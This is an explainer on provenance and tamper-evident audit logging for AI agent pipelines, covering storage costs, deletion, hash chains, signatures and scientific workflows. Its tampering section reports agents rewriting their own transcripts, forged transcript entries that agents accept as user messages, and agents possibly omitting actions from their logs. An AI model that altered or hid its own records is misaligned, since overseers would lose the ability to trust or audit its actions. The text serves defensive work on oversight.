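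Passant, their program for enforcing rules on queries, avoids this overhead because it never builds the provenance. Its average overhead across five database systems was about zero. The main exception was a query that only checks whether a matching row exists. A database normally stops at the first match, but Passant has to make it process all of them. The laboratory couldn't use Passant's speed to estimate how much overhead a stored record of e3 would add.

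Recording an agent's tool calls takes little time compared with running its model. Nian and colleagues report that Aegis, which checks and logs each call before it runs, added a median of 8.3 milliseconds over 1,000 consecutive calls, and 23.1 milliseconds or less in 99% of them. They put a typical model call at 1 to 30 seconds. At the median, 100 tool calls would add less than a second. The test did not cover hundreds of agents sharing one checkpoint, and if a rule holds a call for a person to approve, the wait will be far longer than any of these times.

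On a supercomputer, small delays can hold up thousands of processors. Flowcept, the system behind PROV-AGENT, reduces these delays by collecting records in memory and sending them in bulk while the job continues. Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Agents for Interactive Workflow Provenance*, also put the provenance database and the agent that queries it on machines outside the job. Flowcept's developers have measured near-zero overhead with up to 100,000 tasks on 1,680 processor cores of Summit. However, a crash can erase records that are still in memory, and crashes are often what people want to investigate.

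According to *Exploring the Genesis Platform Capabilities to Accelerate Scientific Discovery in OPAL* (2026), recording every agent decision, model exchange, code execution and supercomputer job on a plant-science platform added under 1% to the running time. A single model inference there took about ten seconds, so 1% is a tenth of a second, which is plenty of time to write a log entry. The percentage could be much higher for a pipeline of quick steps like e3.

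### What agents leave on disk

*The Hidden Footprint* (Yu, Gui and colleagues, 2026) presents AgentFootprint, a benchmark for the data that an agent run leaves behind. The researchers tested eight frameworks (software kits for building agents) in 1,061 runs. Each run started in a fresh folder, and they compared the files before and after. Every framework had the same tasks and tools, and saved sessions as its own documentation describes.

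They also scored whether the saved files were enough to rebuild the conversation that the model had received before any given call:

- 0: the framework saved nothing.
- 1: it saved something, but not call by call.
- 2: it saved separate calls, but no complete copy of what the tools returned.
- 3: it saved a complete and exact record.

In the main test, an agent answered five questions about ten documents totaling about 600 KB of text. The table shows averages over 30 runs per framework, all with the same model.

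| Framework | Questions answered correctly | Data left per task | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | 100% | 5.10 MB | 3 |
| AutoGen | 86% | 2.49 MB | 3 |
| InfiAgent | 100% | 2.12 MB | 3 |
| Agno | 99.3% | 1.15 MB | 3 |
| LlamaIndex | 100% | 0.93 MB | 3 |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | 100% | 0.33 MB | 3 |
| CrewAI | 100% | 0.32 MB | 1 |
| SmolAgents | 100% | None | 0 |

Among the frameworks that saved data and got every answer right, LangGraph had the largest footprint, 15.7 times that of CrewAI, which had the smallest. CrewAI's files can't reproduce the conversation, but the OpenAI Agents SDK scored 3, as LangGraph did, with about a fifteenth of LangGraph's data. Some of LangGraph's extra data may serve other purposes, such as restarting a workflow from the middle. When Yu and colleagues kept only the conversation history, LangGraph and LlamaIndex each needed 0.31 MB and still scored 3.

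To check the top score, the researchers logged 194 requests sent to the model and rebuilt the conversation behind each one from the saved files. All 194 matched, but they used the request log to tell where each call began, and only Agno and InfiAgent had saved the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives the model. Even with a score of 3, a laboratory that wants to rerun e1 without the note n1 would therefore need the version of the code that contained agent A's instructions.

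SmolAgents saved nothing and still answered every question, so a test of task success gives developers no reason to keep records. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, the size of the records that teams submitted with their results also had no detectable relation to how many problems the agent solved. Across 108 submissions, the records ranged from 6.6 KB to 10.6 MB per problem.

### How a 2 KB file becomes 323 MB

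In another test, agents read the same 2 KB status file for 25, 50, 100 or 200 rounds. Yu and colleagues described storage as proportional to the number of rounds raised to the power α, so doubling the rounds doubles the data if α = 1 and quadruples it if α = 2. Three frameworks that save the whole history at every step had exponents of 1.74 (LangGraph), 1.88 (LlamaIndex) and 1.95 (AutoGen). The other frameworks had exponents between 0.73 and 1.20.

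An exponent near 2 is what simple arithmetic predicts. If each round adds 2 KB and the framework then saves the whole history again, 200 rounds leave

2 KB × (1 + 2 + … + 200) = 2 KB × 20,100 = 40,200 KB

or about 40 MB. Each reading of the file would take up only 400 KB in total if the framework saved it once. The table compares this calculation with the measured averages, in megabytes.

| Rounds | One full copy per round, calculated | LlamaIndex | AutoGen | LangGraph |
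|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.65 | 1.1 | 1.7 | 10.1 |
| 50 | 2.6 | 3.7 | 9.8 | 29.6 |
| 100 | 10.1 | 14.7 | 34.9 | 152.6 |
| 200 | 40.2 | 56.3 | 101.7 | 323.2 |

LlamaIndex saves one snapshot of the conversation per turn, and its storage use is fairly close to the calculated amount. The model's own messages and the file format probably account for the difference. AutoGen saves its state every turn and also logs each full request, so it stores two growing copies. LangGraph saves a checkpoint after every "superstep", a stage such as a model call or a tool call, and reading a file and reporting on it takes several stages. In a separate test with identical content, LangGraph stored 3.2 times the size of the material when the model asked for three files at once, and 7.4 times when it asked for them one by one.

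Several full copies per round explain much of the gap between 40 and 323 MB, though Yu and colleagues don't itemise the rest. By their count, LangGraph had stored the average byte about 49 times. It kept 15 times the calculated amount at 100 rounds but 8 times at 200, and the researchers suspect that it merges some checkpoints in long runs. They warn against assuming that the exponents hold beyond 200 rounds.

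Keeping only the newest snapshot cut LlamaIndex's storage for 200 rounds from 56 MB to 645 KB, but that snapshot contains the whole conversation only if nothing earlier has been removed or changed. Agents that run out of context space summarise old messages or cut long tool results. Zheng and Yang, who run a service that provides access to models, report that 80% of its sessions altered earlier context in such ways. (In one sample from the service, 64% of sessions never split into separate histories, so the 80% may count something broader.) If agent A had S7's calibration in view at e1 and left it out of a summary ten samples later, the newest snapshot would no longer show that the model ever received n1.

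Long conversations take up a lot of disk space for the same reason. Ten identical tasks used 95.2 MB in one LangGraph conversation, compared with 5.8 MB in ten separate conversations. Starting a new conversation for each sample, which stops taint labels from spreading, would therefore also save disk space.

### Keeping each distinct piece once

Most of this data is repetition, which content-addressed storage removes. The software computes a hash of each piece of text, stores the text once under that hash, and puts the hash wherever the text appeared. For a 2 KB file that appears 200 times, this reduces storage from 400 KB to about 8 KB, including 32 bytes for each of the 200 hashes.

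Yu and colleagues wrote a program of about 300 lines that goes through the files a run has left behind, moves every string longer than 1 KB into a compressed store, and leaves a hash and a short preview in its place. The data shrank by a factor ranging from 4.8 for the OpenAI Agents SDK to 32.7 for AutoGen, whose event log and snapshots repeat the same messages. LangGraph's data went from 5.10 MB to 0.50 MB. All 310 files passed the checks after restoration, and every framework kept its score.

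Ordinary compression of a whole run saves even more space. It would reduce LangGraph's data to about 0.04 MB, but reading one entry would then require unpacking everything. Compression inside a database saves much less. Zheng and Yang exported records from their own PostgreSQL database and compressed them 20-fold, while PostgreSQL's built-in compression achieved less than 2-fold. Database compression usually works on one block at a time, so it misses text that recurs in other blocks.

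Content addressing recognises only exact copies, so LangGraph's checkpoints, which differ slightly from turn to turn, each count as new. Besides saving space, it can help the laboratory trace the bad calibration forwards. If the store keeps n1 as a separate piece, a search for its hash finds every prompt that included the note, which is the first step in the trace. Under the researchers' settings, a note shorter than 1 KB would stay in the text, so the laboratory would have to lower that limit to store it separately.

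### Smaller expressions for query results

Provenance polynomials also contain repetition. A circuit avoids much of it by keeping each expression factorised, and it also lets different results share parts. If 500 later results use q1, each can point to the one node for q1 without repeating its expression. ProvSQL's identifiers help with this sharing because a repeated step gets the same identifier as before, which is content addressing applied to steps of a calculation.

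Sen and colleagues tried three places to keep ProvSQL's circuit. An ordinary database table caused conflicts when several queries wrote to it at once. Shared memory ran out of room and could lose the circuit in a failure. They settled on files outside the database that only grow. A single process manages access to the files, and the operating system keeps the most used parts in memory. With this design, the relative overhead on their own test queries stayed nearly constant as the database grew from 1 to 10 GB.

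Totals and averages were again difficult to handle. A benchmark query with eight of them ran out of memory once the database was larger than 2 GB. Using a record can also take more memory than making it. On the 1 GB database, ProvSQL captured provenance for all 29 test queries, but ran out of memory on three when computing probabilities from that provenance.

### A database for agent records

Large AI services have far more to store. Zheng and Yang imagine a data centre with a million H100 chips, each producing 2,000 tokens a second, and agents that send 50 tokens to the model for every token they get back, for a total of 102 billion tokens a second. At four bytes per token, logging everything would take about 35 petabytes (35 million gigabytes) of storage a day. The estimate assumes that every chip is always busy and that nobody removes the repeated tokens, which make up most of the total.

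TrajectoryDB is a proposed database for agents' histories. Storing these histories is difficult because different questions need different arrangements of the same data. Replaying agent A's session is fastest if all its text is in one place. Counting failed tool calls across 10,000 sessions is fastest if the software can read one field and skip the text. The laboratory's forward search from n1 follows links from item to item, so it needs neither arrangement. An ordinary relational database can follow links, but slowly when the chains are long or branch a lot. Graph databases follow links quickly but handle large texts poorly. Flowcept lets its users choose, offering MongoDB for filtering, LMDB for rapid writing and Neo4j for following links.

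A database can work out which step each message belongs to when the message arrives, which slows intake, or repeat that work in every later query. Zheng and Yang cite the database company ClickHouse, which replaced the OpenTelemetry software that parsed its incoming logs and then handled 20 times as much data with less than a tenth of the processor time. The database also can't safely decide that a session is over, because some sessions on Zheng and Yang's service resumed after hours or days.

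The most expensive queries need a language model to read the records, for example to find claims that the evidence didn't support. TrajectoryDB would save each such judgement with its own lineage, including the text, the model and the criterion, so that later queries could reuse it and the database could detect when the judgement was out of date. TrajectoryDB is only a design, and Zheng and Yang have no performance figures for it. Until something like it exists, the laboratory might reserve expensive checks for claims that matter. For example, it might run a BLIP search, which costs slightly more than the model's original answer, on approved claims like c1 but not on every draft.

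### How much detail to record

*ProvCards* (2026) describes a trade-off in which detailed provenance makes it easier to reconstruct what happened but takes more computing time and organisational effort. A small laboratory can manage the computing load. If agent A handled 200 samples a day with a 100 KB prompt for each, storing every prompt in full would take 20 MB a day, or about 7 GB a year, before compression.

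A sensible rule is to save in full whatever nobody could recreate later. Yu and colleagues sort saved data into decisions (the model's outputs), observations (what tools returned), derivations (such as snapshots and summaries) and duplicates. Decisions can rarely be regenerated, and some observations never can. In the assay pipeline, that means saving agent A's response, the text of n1 as A received it, and a copy of the web page w1, which may change. The laboratory wouldn't need to save q1 if it kept r2, r3, t1 and the query, because it could recompute q1 from them.

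Summaries don't fit this scheme well. Yu and colleagues class them with the data that a framework derives from other data, but if a model wrote the summary, running it again may produce a different one. If agent B read the summary, it belongs with the observations, because it was part of B's prompt.

### Records that someone has to delete

Yu and colleagues are concerned mainly with the obligations that come with keeping data, and less with the price of disks. Suppose S7 came from a patient who is entitled to have the laboratory delete their data. If the framework saves the whole history at every step, the patient's name could be in hundreds of checkpoints and logs. Good lineage helps because the forward search that finds everything derived from a bad calibration also finds everything derived from a patient's record.

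Content-addressed storage leaves fewer copies to find but complicates deletion. Removing the patient's run from the log removes only the references, and the text stays in the store. Deleting the text immediately could damage other runs that refer to it. Yu and colleagues recommend counting the references to each piece and deleting the piece when none are left. That doesn't help if note n1 names the patient and 300 other claims depend on it. The laboratory could replace the note with a version that omits the name, but the record would then no longer show exactly what the model received.

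Hashes can also reveal information. If the laboratory sends out a standard report in which only the patient's name varies, someone with a list of 1,000 patients could fill in the report for each one, compute the hashes, and see which appears in the log, even after the laboratory had deleted the text. Yu and colleagues suggest adding a salt, a random value mixed into the hash, where outsiders must not be able to detect matching texts, and keeping a separate store for each customer. If the laboratory uses one secret salt for everything, anyone who obtains it can make the same guesses. Using a different salt for each text and destroying it along with the text prevents this, but identical texts then have different hashes, so the laboratory has to store each copy.

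Data is easier to remove from ProvSQL's circuits. The label for a stored row is a random identifier, so the laboratory could delete the contents of r2 and keep the expression r2·t1 + r3·t1. But the expression for a maximum or a total contains the readings themselves, such as the 4.8 in r2⊗4.8.

Without r2's contents, the laboratory could still show that S7 had two sufficient readings, but nobody could check whether 4.8 was right. Nian and colleagues treat privacy as a limit on what evidence a system may collect and keep, and their rules require an auditor who needs a deleted field to return the verdict "undecided". If the laboratory expects such a deletion, it can run the check beforehand and record who compared r2 with the instrument file, when, and whether the two agreed.

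## Tampering and false records

When the calibration note n1 turns out to be wrong, someone may want to keep the search for affected results from reaching the claim c1. They would only have to edit the record of e3, the database query, to remove r2 from its inputs. A forward search from n1 would then stop at r2, and nobody would recheck c1.

An outsider could make that edit by breaking into the machine that holds the log, and a database administrator could make it without breaking in. A hijacked component could do it too, because most agents keep their log in a simple text file that a malicious tool can overwrite, according to *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026). The agent may even control the log, because it writes its own transcript to files that its tools can modify. In an operating system, by contrast, the kernel writes the audit trail for the programs it runs. *Ring-0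 by Default* (2026) examined three command-line agents and found that two rewrote their transcripts in a "bypass" mode.

Most defences make a log tamper-evident, which means that a reader can detect a later change, though nothing stops anyone from making it.

### A hash chain over the five steps

In a hash chain, each log entry contains the hash of the entry before it. If H is the hash function, the chain for the assay pipeline is:

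```
h1 = H(1, record of e1, 0)
h2 = H(2, record of e2, h1)
h3 = H(3, record of e3, h2)
h4 = H(4, record of e4, h3)
h5 = H(5, record of e5, h4)
```

Each entry stores its number, its record, the previous entry's hash (the link) and its own hash. To verify the log, a program recomputes each entry's hash and compares each link with the hash of the entry before it.

Suppose the administrator removes r2 from the record of e3. The table shows what happens as the administrator tries to cover the change.

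| What the administrator changes | Check that fails |
|---|---|
| The record of e3 | Entry 3's own hash |
| Also h3 | Entry 4's link, which is still the old h3 |
| Also the link in entry 4 | Entry 4's own hash, which covers the link |
| Also h4, the link in entry 5, and h5 | None |

Other changes leave different marks. Deleting e3 leaves a gap in the numbering, and the link in e4 no longer matches any entry. Swapping two entries breaks the links around them. A forged entry inserted between e3 and e4 can link correctly to e3, but e4 then follows the wrong entry and has the wrong number.

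*AuditWeave* (Nakrani, 2026) describes a small Python library that chains events in this way. Nakrani tested it with random edits, swaps, deletions and insertions, 500 of each, and verification caught all 2,000. Nakrani treats this as a check on the code, since the result follows from how the chain works. AuditWeave can't by itself detect someone who recomputes the whole chain, which isn't hard because computing a hash needs no secret. The library took about four seconds to chain 100,000 events, and an attacker could rewrite them just as fast.

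Deleting entries from the end is even easier. If the manager regrets the approval and deletes entry 5, the other four still pass every check, because no later entry contains h5.

A chain also makes it harder to delete data for privacy. If the record of e2 contained a patient's name and h2 covered that name, erasing it would look like tampering. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a design that keeps its chain on a different machine from the agent. The design computes each entry's hash from a digest (itself a hash) of the sensitive text. The operator can then erase the text and keep the digest, and the chain still verifies. A new entry records the erasure.

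### Holding the latest hash elsewhere

The administrator's rewritten chain ends in a different h5. If the laboratory had emailed the original h5 to its client on the day of the approval, the client could prove that the log had changed since. That one short code covers all five entries, so it would also reveal that entry 5 was missing. To identify which entry changed, someone would also need an old copy of the log.

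Whoever holds the hash is an outside witness (unrelated to the witnesses of a query result). Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, compare several candidates. A timestamping authority signs the hash together with the time. A transparency log is a shared log that only grows and that others can check. A public blockchain has no single operator, so two organisations in a dispute need not have agreed beforehand on whom to trust. For an internal audit, the researchers think storage that permits no overwriting is enough. For two organisations with an agreed auditor, they expect a timestamp or transparency log to be cheaper and simpler than a blockchain. The laboratory and the company that runs agent B could settle this in their contract. *NovaFabric* (2026) signs the records of a whole agent session, adds a trusted timestamp and enters the result in a log for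 each customer.

The Agent Flight Recorder gathers events into batches of 100 and puts one hash per batch on a blockchain. Bindschaedler and colleagues altered a log of 10,000 events at ten places, including the last two events, and counted how often verification detected the tampering.

| Tampering | Hash chain only | With a Merkle tree for each batch | With a hash on the blockchain |
|---|---|---|---|
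| Editing an event | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Deleting an event | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Swapping events | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Writing a second, self-consistent version | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The chain missed edits and deletions only at the last event. The 100% figures in the middle column are less reassuring than they look, because the tampering in the first three rows left the stored hashes unchanged. Someone with full write access would do what the last row describes, and only the outside hash caught that.

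Even then, an attacker who acts before a batch closes can rewrite whatever it contains so far. At one event per second, that leaves up to 100 seconds of unprotected history. An operator can also delay sending the hashes, so someone has to check that they keep arriving. After a break-in, only the earlier entries can be trusted, because an intruder who controls the machine can add false entries that the recorder will chain and anchor like any others.

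### Short proofs about long logs

To find out whether e3 belongs to a chain that ends in h5, an auditor has to work through the entries between them. A Merkle tree makes this much cheaper by combining hashes in pairs. In a simplified version for the five entries, a1 to a5 are the hashes of the entries, and

```
b1 = H(a1, a2)      b2 = H(a3, a4)
c  = H(b1, b2)
root = H(c, a5)
```

To show that e3 is in the log, the laboratory gives its client e3, a4, b1 and a5. The client computes a3, then b2, c and the root, and compares the result with the root it already holds. It doesn't need to see the other four entries. *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) reports that such a proof takes 3 KB for a log of 80 million events, while a hash chain might need 800 MB.

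The tree can also prove that a log has only grown. After e3, the root was H(b1, a3). Suppose the client kept that root and now receives the root for all five entries. The laboratory sends b1, a3, a4 and a5. The client recomputes the old root from b1 and a3, and the new root from all four. If both match, the first three entries are the same in both versions.

Crosby and Wallach assume that the party keeping the log is dishonest, and their design detects tampering only if others ask for proofs. Whoever submits an event must pass the new root to an auditor immediately, so that the submitter and the log keeper can't later agree to roll the log back. Auditors must also compare the roots they receive. Otherwise the company that runs agent B could show the laboratory a log in which B read the web page w1 and show a regulator one in which it didn't, and both logs would pass every check.

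Certificate Transparency applies this method to the certificates that identify websites, and *Right to History* (2026) applies it to the actions of AI agents. However, a proof that an entry is in the log does not show whether any events were left out.

### Signatures

Anyone can compute a hash, but a digital signature requires a private key. *The Case of the Fake Picasso* (Hasan, Sion and Winslett, 2009) uses signatures to protect a document's history as it passes from person to person. In its example, a doctor misreads a patient's test results, other doctors base their treatment on the misreading, and the patient sues. The first doctor has a reason to alter the record. If that doctor had been innocent, the others might have had a reason to forge a record.

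In their scheme, each person who changes the document adds an entry with a signature. Leaving out two fields for keys and certificates, signature number i is

```
Ci = sign( H(who, what changed, hash of the new document), Ci−1 )
```

with the key of the person who made the change. Since each signature covers the one before it, an administrator who altered e3 would need new signatures for e3, e4 and e5, each with a different key. The chemist couldn't later deny having signed the entry for 4.8. The hash of the document also ties a history to its file, so nobody can attach the clean record of one sample's file to another's.

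Under this scheme, two conspirators can't remove a third person's entry from between their own, or invent one there, if an honest person has signed after them. But the end of the chain remains weak. If a document passes through six people, A to F, then F can drop E's entry with D's help and pretend that the document came straight from D. Hasan and colleagues don't think technical means alone can prevent this.

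These protections depend on who holds the signing keys. If one logging program signs every entry with a key stored on its own machine, an intruder who takes the key can rewrite the chain of entries and sign it again.

Hasan and colleagues also record changes to a document but not reads, arguing that people can always read something through an unmonitored channel and retype it later. That applies to the chemist, who may have seen the calibration anywhere. It's less of a problem for agent A, as long as the log of its prompts is complete and accurate.

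### Trusted hardware

The defences so far rely on the program that writes the log, and trusted hardware can show which program that was. A trusted execution environment is a part of a processor that shields code and data even from the computer's own operating system. The processor hashes the code and data loaded there and signs a report of the hash with a built-in key. Through remote attestation, an outsider can compare this report with the approved version of the program. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) explains that this evidence depends on the quality of the hardware, an up-to-date list of approved versions, and trust in the manufacturer.

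The company that runs agent B could place the program that passes on B's tool calls in such an environment. The laboratory could then check that the company hadn't swapped the program for a version that skips entries. Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest this as future work, and note that someone could still defeat the protection with a stolen key or by sending calls around the program.

*AI Identity* (2026) describes a related method for proving that a particular model produced a particular output, which could confirm that the company used the model it named at e4. But the hardware runs whatever code it receives, so if the approved program has a bug that drops every second tool call, the attestation will still be valid even though half the calls are missing.

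### A second writer

Detecting an event that was never logged requires a record kept by someone other than the log's writer. *Hearsay* (2026) examined sixteen agent frameworks and found that in all of them, only the harness, the software that runs the agent, wrote the record. The researchers also ran fourteen tasks on five harnesses and gave the records to language models and a panel of people. These readers could name what had gone wrong in up to nine runs out of ten, but the best of them noticed only half of the alterations the researchers had made to the records. By comparing the harness's record with a separate ledger of everything that passed between harness and model, the researchers could see what the harness had left out and what it had added.

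*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) describes a test in which a hash chain over a harness's own log flagged none of 28 planted omissions and fabrications, while a log outside the harness flagged all 28.

In Zhao's invented example, a firm requires a person to approve every email with an attachment that its agent sends to outsiders. The agent's log is signed and chained, passes verification, and lists three such emails. The firm's mail gateway, which every outgoing email has to pass through, recorded four. The agent may have hidden one, or a person may have sent it from the same account, so Zhao's verdict on that email is "undecidable" until another record shows who sent it.

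Zhao also proves that if an agent could have broken a rule without changing any of the independent records, no sound method can confirm from those records that it kept the rule. Signing the agent's own entries doesn't help, because omitting an action doesn't change the signed entries. Refuting a claim takes less evidence, since one action that certainly happened and a complete log of permissions with none for that action are enough.

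The laboratory already has some second writers. The database can keep its own log of what agents A and B read and wrote, and the second instrument's file can support the chemist's statement about the 4.8, which a hash cannot do.

In *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (Sterling, 2026), the working agents can only propose actions to a "meta-agent", which checks each proposal against a fixed list of rules. Only the meta-agent can change the system's shared state or write to the log. In Sterling's example, a system has a budget of $100,000, and one agent proposes to spend $45,000 and another $60,000. If each agent checked only its own spending against the budget, both might go ahead, for a total of $105,000. The meta-agent checks both proposals and rejects one. It writes exactly one log entry for each decision, and the entry for a rejection names the rule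 that the proposal would have broken.

Allowing only one program to write to a log also prevents accidental loss of records. Two programs writing to the same log at once silently lost 9.66% of the records, and eight lost 31.32%, according to *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026).

Sterling proves that the log records every decision faithfully, but does not cover whether outside information is correct when it arrives. In the laboratory, a meta-agent would log agent A's proposal to write 4.2 and its own acceptance, but the calibration would be just as wrong.

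### False statements of origin

Some records are false from the start because the material misstates its source. Suppose web page w1 contains the line "Note from the laboratory's technician: S7 rechecked and confirmed". If the software running agent B files that line under the technician's name, hashes and signatures will only preserve the error.

In *Ring-0 by Default*, researchers placed a forged record in the saved transcripts of three agents and resumed the sessions. All three agents loaded the record as a message from the user. Anyone who later traced the agents' actions would arrive at a request that the user never made.

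The remedy is to determine a text's origin from how it arrived. The record for w1 should contain the page's address and the time B fetched it, and should treat the technician's name as part of the page's content. CaMeL and FIDES, which track labels outside the model, work this way. For saved transcripts, the software could keep a hash chain where the agent can't reach it and check the transcript against it before resuming. A forged message would then fail the check, like any other inserted entry. The technician could also sign real notes, so that an unsigned one would stand out. But n1 really is from the technician, so a signature on it would be valid.

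Approvals need the same care, since "the manager approved this" is also a claim about origin. In another of Zhao's invented cases, the agent's log contains a confirmation from its chat window under an employee's account, but the firm's authorization server, which issues permissions, has no record of a permission covering the email. Zhao counts this as a violation if the server's log is complete, though the confirmation may have been sincere. For e5, the laboratory should have its login system record the approval, because a line in agent B's own log would be weak evidence.

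### What current systems do

*Auditable Agents*, by Nian and colleagues, grades log protection on four levels. The right-hand column applies each level to the altered record of e3.

| Level | Protection | If the administrator alters e3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | No trace |
| 1 | Append-only storage, without hashes that bind the entries | No trace, if the administrator can get around the storage's restrictions |
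| 2 | Hash chain | Detectable, unless the administrator recomputes the later hashes |
| 3 | Signed entries or batches | Detectable, unless the administrator has the signing key |

Aegis, their program for checking tool calls, reaches level 3. Few of the other approaches they compared had any protection, though the audit-trail framework of Ojewale and colleagues was an exception. The scale doesn't account for who holds the key, whether an outsider holds a recent hash, or whether every event reached the log. An agent that left out e3 and signed the rest would also score 3.

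Nian and colleagues also report finding 617 security problems in a scan of six well-known open-source agent projects, including OpenHands and SWE-agent. The scanner rated 269 of the problems critical. In 64% of cases, a tool accepted input from the model without checking it, which can let planted instructions run commands. Such commands could make a component overwrite its own log. But the scan looked for security flaws, so it doesn't show how many of the projects protect their logs. The researchers built the scanner themselves, and nobody outside the group seems to have repeated the scan.

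*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* reports that the cybersecurity centre of the US standards agency NIST has called for logs that resist tampering by the agents themselves. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* asks organisations that deploy agents to make their logs tamper-evident.

Most research systems don't yet report protections against tampering. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang et al.) sorts traces into merely logged, tamper-evident, and attested. The observability and provenance systems it compares, including PROV-AGENT, report no tamper-evidence, signing or attestation. Some may have protections that their papers leave out, and the survey isn't exhaustive. Still, anyone who adopts one of these systems for the assay pipeline should assume that whoever holds the log can change it.

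## Use in scientific workflows

Scientists kept lineage records long before AI agents existed, mostly so they could repeat their own work. A scientific workflow is a chain of programs that software runs in order, often on several machines, passing data from one to the next. *Towards Advancing Research with Workflows* (2026), which came out of a meeting of specialists in Amsterdam, explains that researchers adopted workflows to handle large datasets and distributed computers and to keep results reproducible. People can't reliably remember which version of each file went into every step of a long workflow, but the software has to open those files to run the steps, so it can record them with little extra work.

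Materials scientists use AiiDA, an open-source platform that runs simulations and stores each one, with its inputs and outputs, as a graph. RO-Crate, a format for packaging research data with a machine-readable description, can also hold the provenance of a workflow run. *AI-Driven Scientific Computing Workflows* (2026), a review of the field, cites work on RO-Crate alongside PROV-AGENT.

Agents make these records harder to interpret. In *LLM Agents for Interactive Workflow Provenance*, Souza and colleagues distinguish prospective provenance, the planned structure of a workflow, from retrospective provenance, the record of what ran. In an ordinary workflow, a scientist can compare the two to find the step that went wrong. An agent chooses its steps as it goes and may choose different ones the next time, so there may be no plan to compare with, in which case the record of the run is the only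 full description of the method.

Agents also produce more work than people can check. *Bohrium + SciMaster* (2025), which describes a platform for research agents, argues that the large volume of AI-assisted analyses and manuscripts is straining peer review and makes traceability a basic requirement.

*Toward FAIR and AI-Ready Data* (2026), an assessment of data from the GlueX physics experiment at Jefferson Lab in the US, proposes conditions that a workflow should meet before any agent may run it. The workflow needs an owner with scientific authority over it, versioned definitions of its inputs and outputs, a known software environment, limits on its parameters, and a defined provenance record. An agent could then find data, request an approved workflow and propose corrections, but could not approve a calibration. In the assay pipeline, that rule would have left n1 unchanged, since a technician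 wrote the note, but it would have given someone the job of approving it.

### A metal printer with an agent in the loop

Oak Ridge National Laboratory, a US government laboratory in Tennessee, has been developing a metal 3D printing process that an AI agent helps control. Uneven heating and cooling during printing leaves forces locked inside the part, called residual stress, which can distort or crack it. According to the laboratory's *Autonomous Additive Manufacturing*, the project aims to bring residual stress at least twice as close to the desired pattern as current methods do, so that a part is safe to use straight away.

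Souza and colleagues chose this process as the test case for PROV-AGENT, their extension of PROV. The process repeats four steps for each layer of metal:

1. Sensors measure the layer, and a driver program sends the data to a supercomputer.
2. A physics model simulates the consequences of several possible control settings for the coming layers.
3. An analysis routine scores each setting.
4. The agent gives GPT-4o the scores, its own previous decisions and guidance from the users, and chooses a setting.

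The choice made for one layer goes into the agent's context for the next. If the model misreads the scores at layer 2, it may still be working from that mistake at layer 900.

In PROV, with shortened names, the record of layer 2 looks roughly like this:

```
used(driver_2, setup)           wasGeneratedBy(sensor_2, driver_2)
used(physics_2, sensor_2)       wasGeneratedBy(control_2, physics_2)
used(evaluation_2, control_2)   wasGeneratedBy(scores_2, evaluation_2)
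used(tool_2, control_2)         used(tool_2, scores_2)
used(tool_2, decision_1)        wasInformedBy(tool_2, call_2)
wasGeneratedBy(decision_2, tool_2)
```

Here "setup" is the scientist's description of the experiment, "control_2" holds the simulated results for each setting, and "call_2" is the call to GPT-4o. The call has its own links to the prompt and the response.

### Five questions about a print

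Souza and colleagues give five example queries for this record. The table follows each one from layer 2.

| Question | Path through the record |
|---|---|
| 1. What is the complete lineage of a decision? | decision_2, tool_2, then scores_2, control_2 and decision_1, then back through the evaluation and the physics model to sensor_2 and the setup |
| 2. What did the agent decide at layer 2, from which options, and why? | decision_2, tool_2, then scores_2, control_2 and the model's response |
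| 3. What were the prompt and response behind a surprising decision? | decision_2, tool_2, call_2, then the prompt and the response |
| 4. How did a decision influence later steps? | decision_2, tool_3, decision_3, tool_4 and so on to the last layer |
| 5. Where did wrong data come from, and where did it go? | Backwards from the faulty decision to the sensor data, then forwards to the later results |

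Queries 2 and 3 are short lookups and probably the most useful of the five. An engineer surprised by a decision can read exactly what the model received and wrote, but the "why" in query 2 is only the model's own explanation.

Queries 1 and 4 return far more. In a print with 1,000 layers, the lineage of the last decision contains the setup, 1,000 sets each of sensor data, control results and scores, and 999 earlier decisions, for a total of 4,000 items, not counting prompts. Query 4, run from layer 2, returns all 998 later decisions, whether or not decision_2 affected them. Only reruns without decision_2 would show which of them it changed.

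The links Souza and colleagues describe also seem to leave out a physical influence. Decision_2 changes how the printer lays down the metal that the sensors measure at layer 3. But the only recorded input to the driver at layer 3 is the setup, so someone tracing a strange reading in sensor_3 would never reach decision_2. Adding one statement per layer, such as used(driver_3, decision_2), would fix this.

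Souza and colleagues ran the queries on a workflow that mimics the printing process across sensors, cloud services and a supercomputer. This showed that one graph can hold both the agent's calls and the ordinary computing steps, and that a program can follow the links between them. They asked query 3 in plain English through a chat window. They call the evaluation preliminary, and they did not measure how often the answers were right, how long an engineer needed to find a fault, or whether finding it improved the print. Queries 3 and 5 also start from a decision already known to be faulty, and no part of the test relied on lineage to reveal that a fault existed.

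### Whether the real printer runs this way

When Souza and colleagues wrote in 2025, the live connection between the printer's sensors and the simulation was unfinished. That November, Rosendo, DeWitt and colleagues presented a follow-up, *AI Agents for Enabling Autonomous Experiments*, which describes a system that lets scientists direct the process in plain language through several agents. They still evaluated the system with a simulation of the manufacturing site.

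Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *ORNL researchers showcase AI-driven science at national expo* (2026) reports that by May 2026 Stephen DeWitt, who worked on both papers, had demonstrated LOOP, a system that monitors metal parts in real time and adjusts the printing automatically. That suggests the sensor link now works. However, Oak Ridge doesn't describe LOOP as the finished form of the 2025 workflow, and its account of the demonstration doesn't mention provenance. The printer may well be running with an agent in the loop, but there is no public evidence that anyone uses the five queries on a real print.

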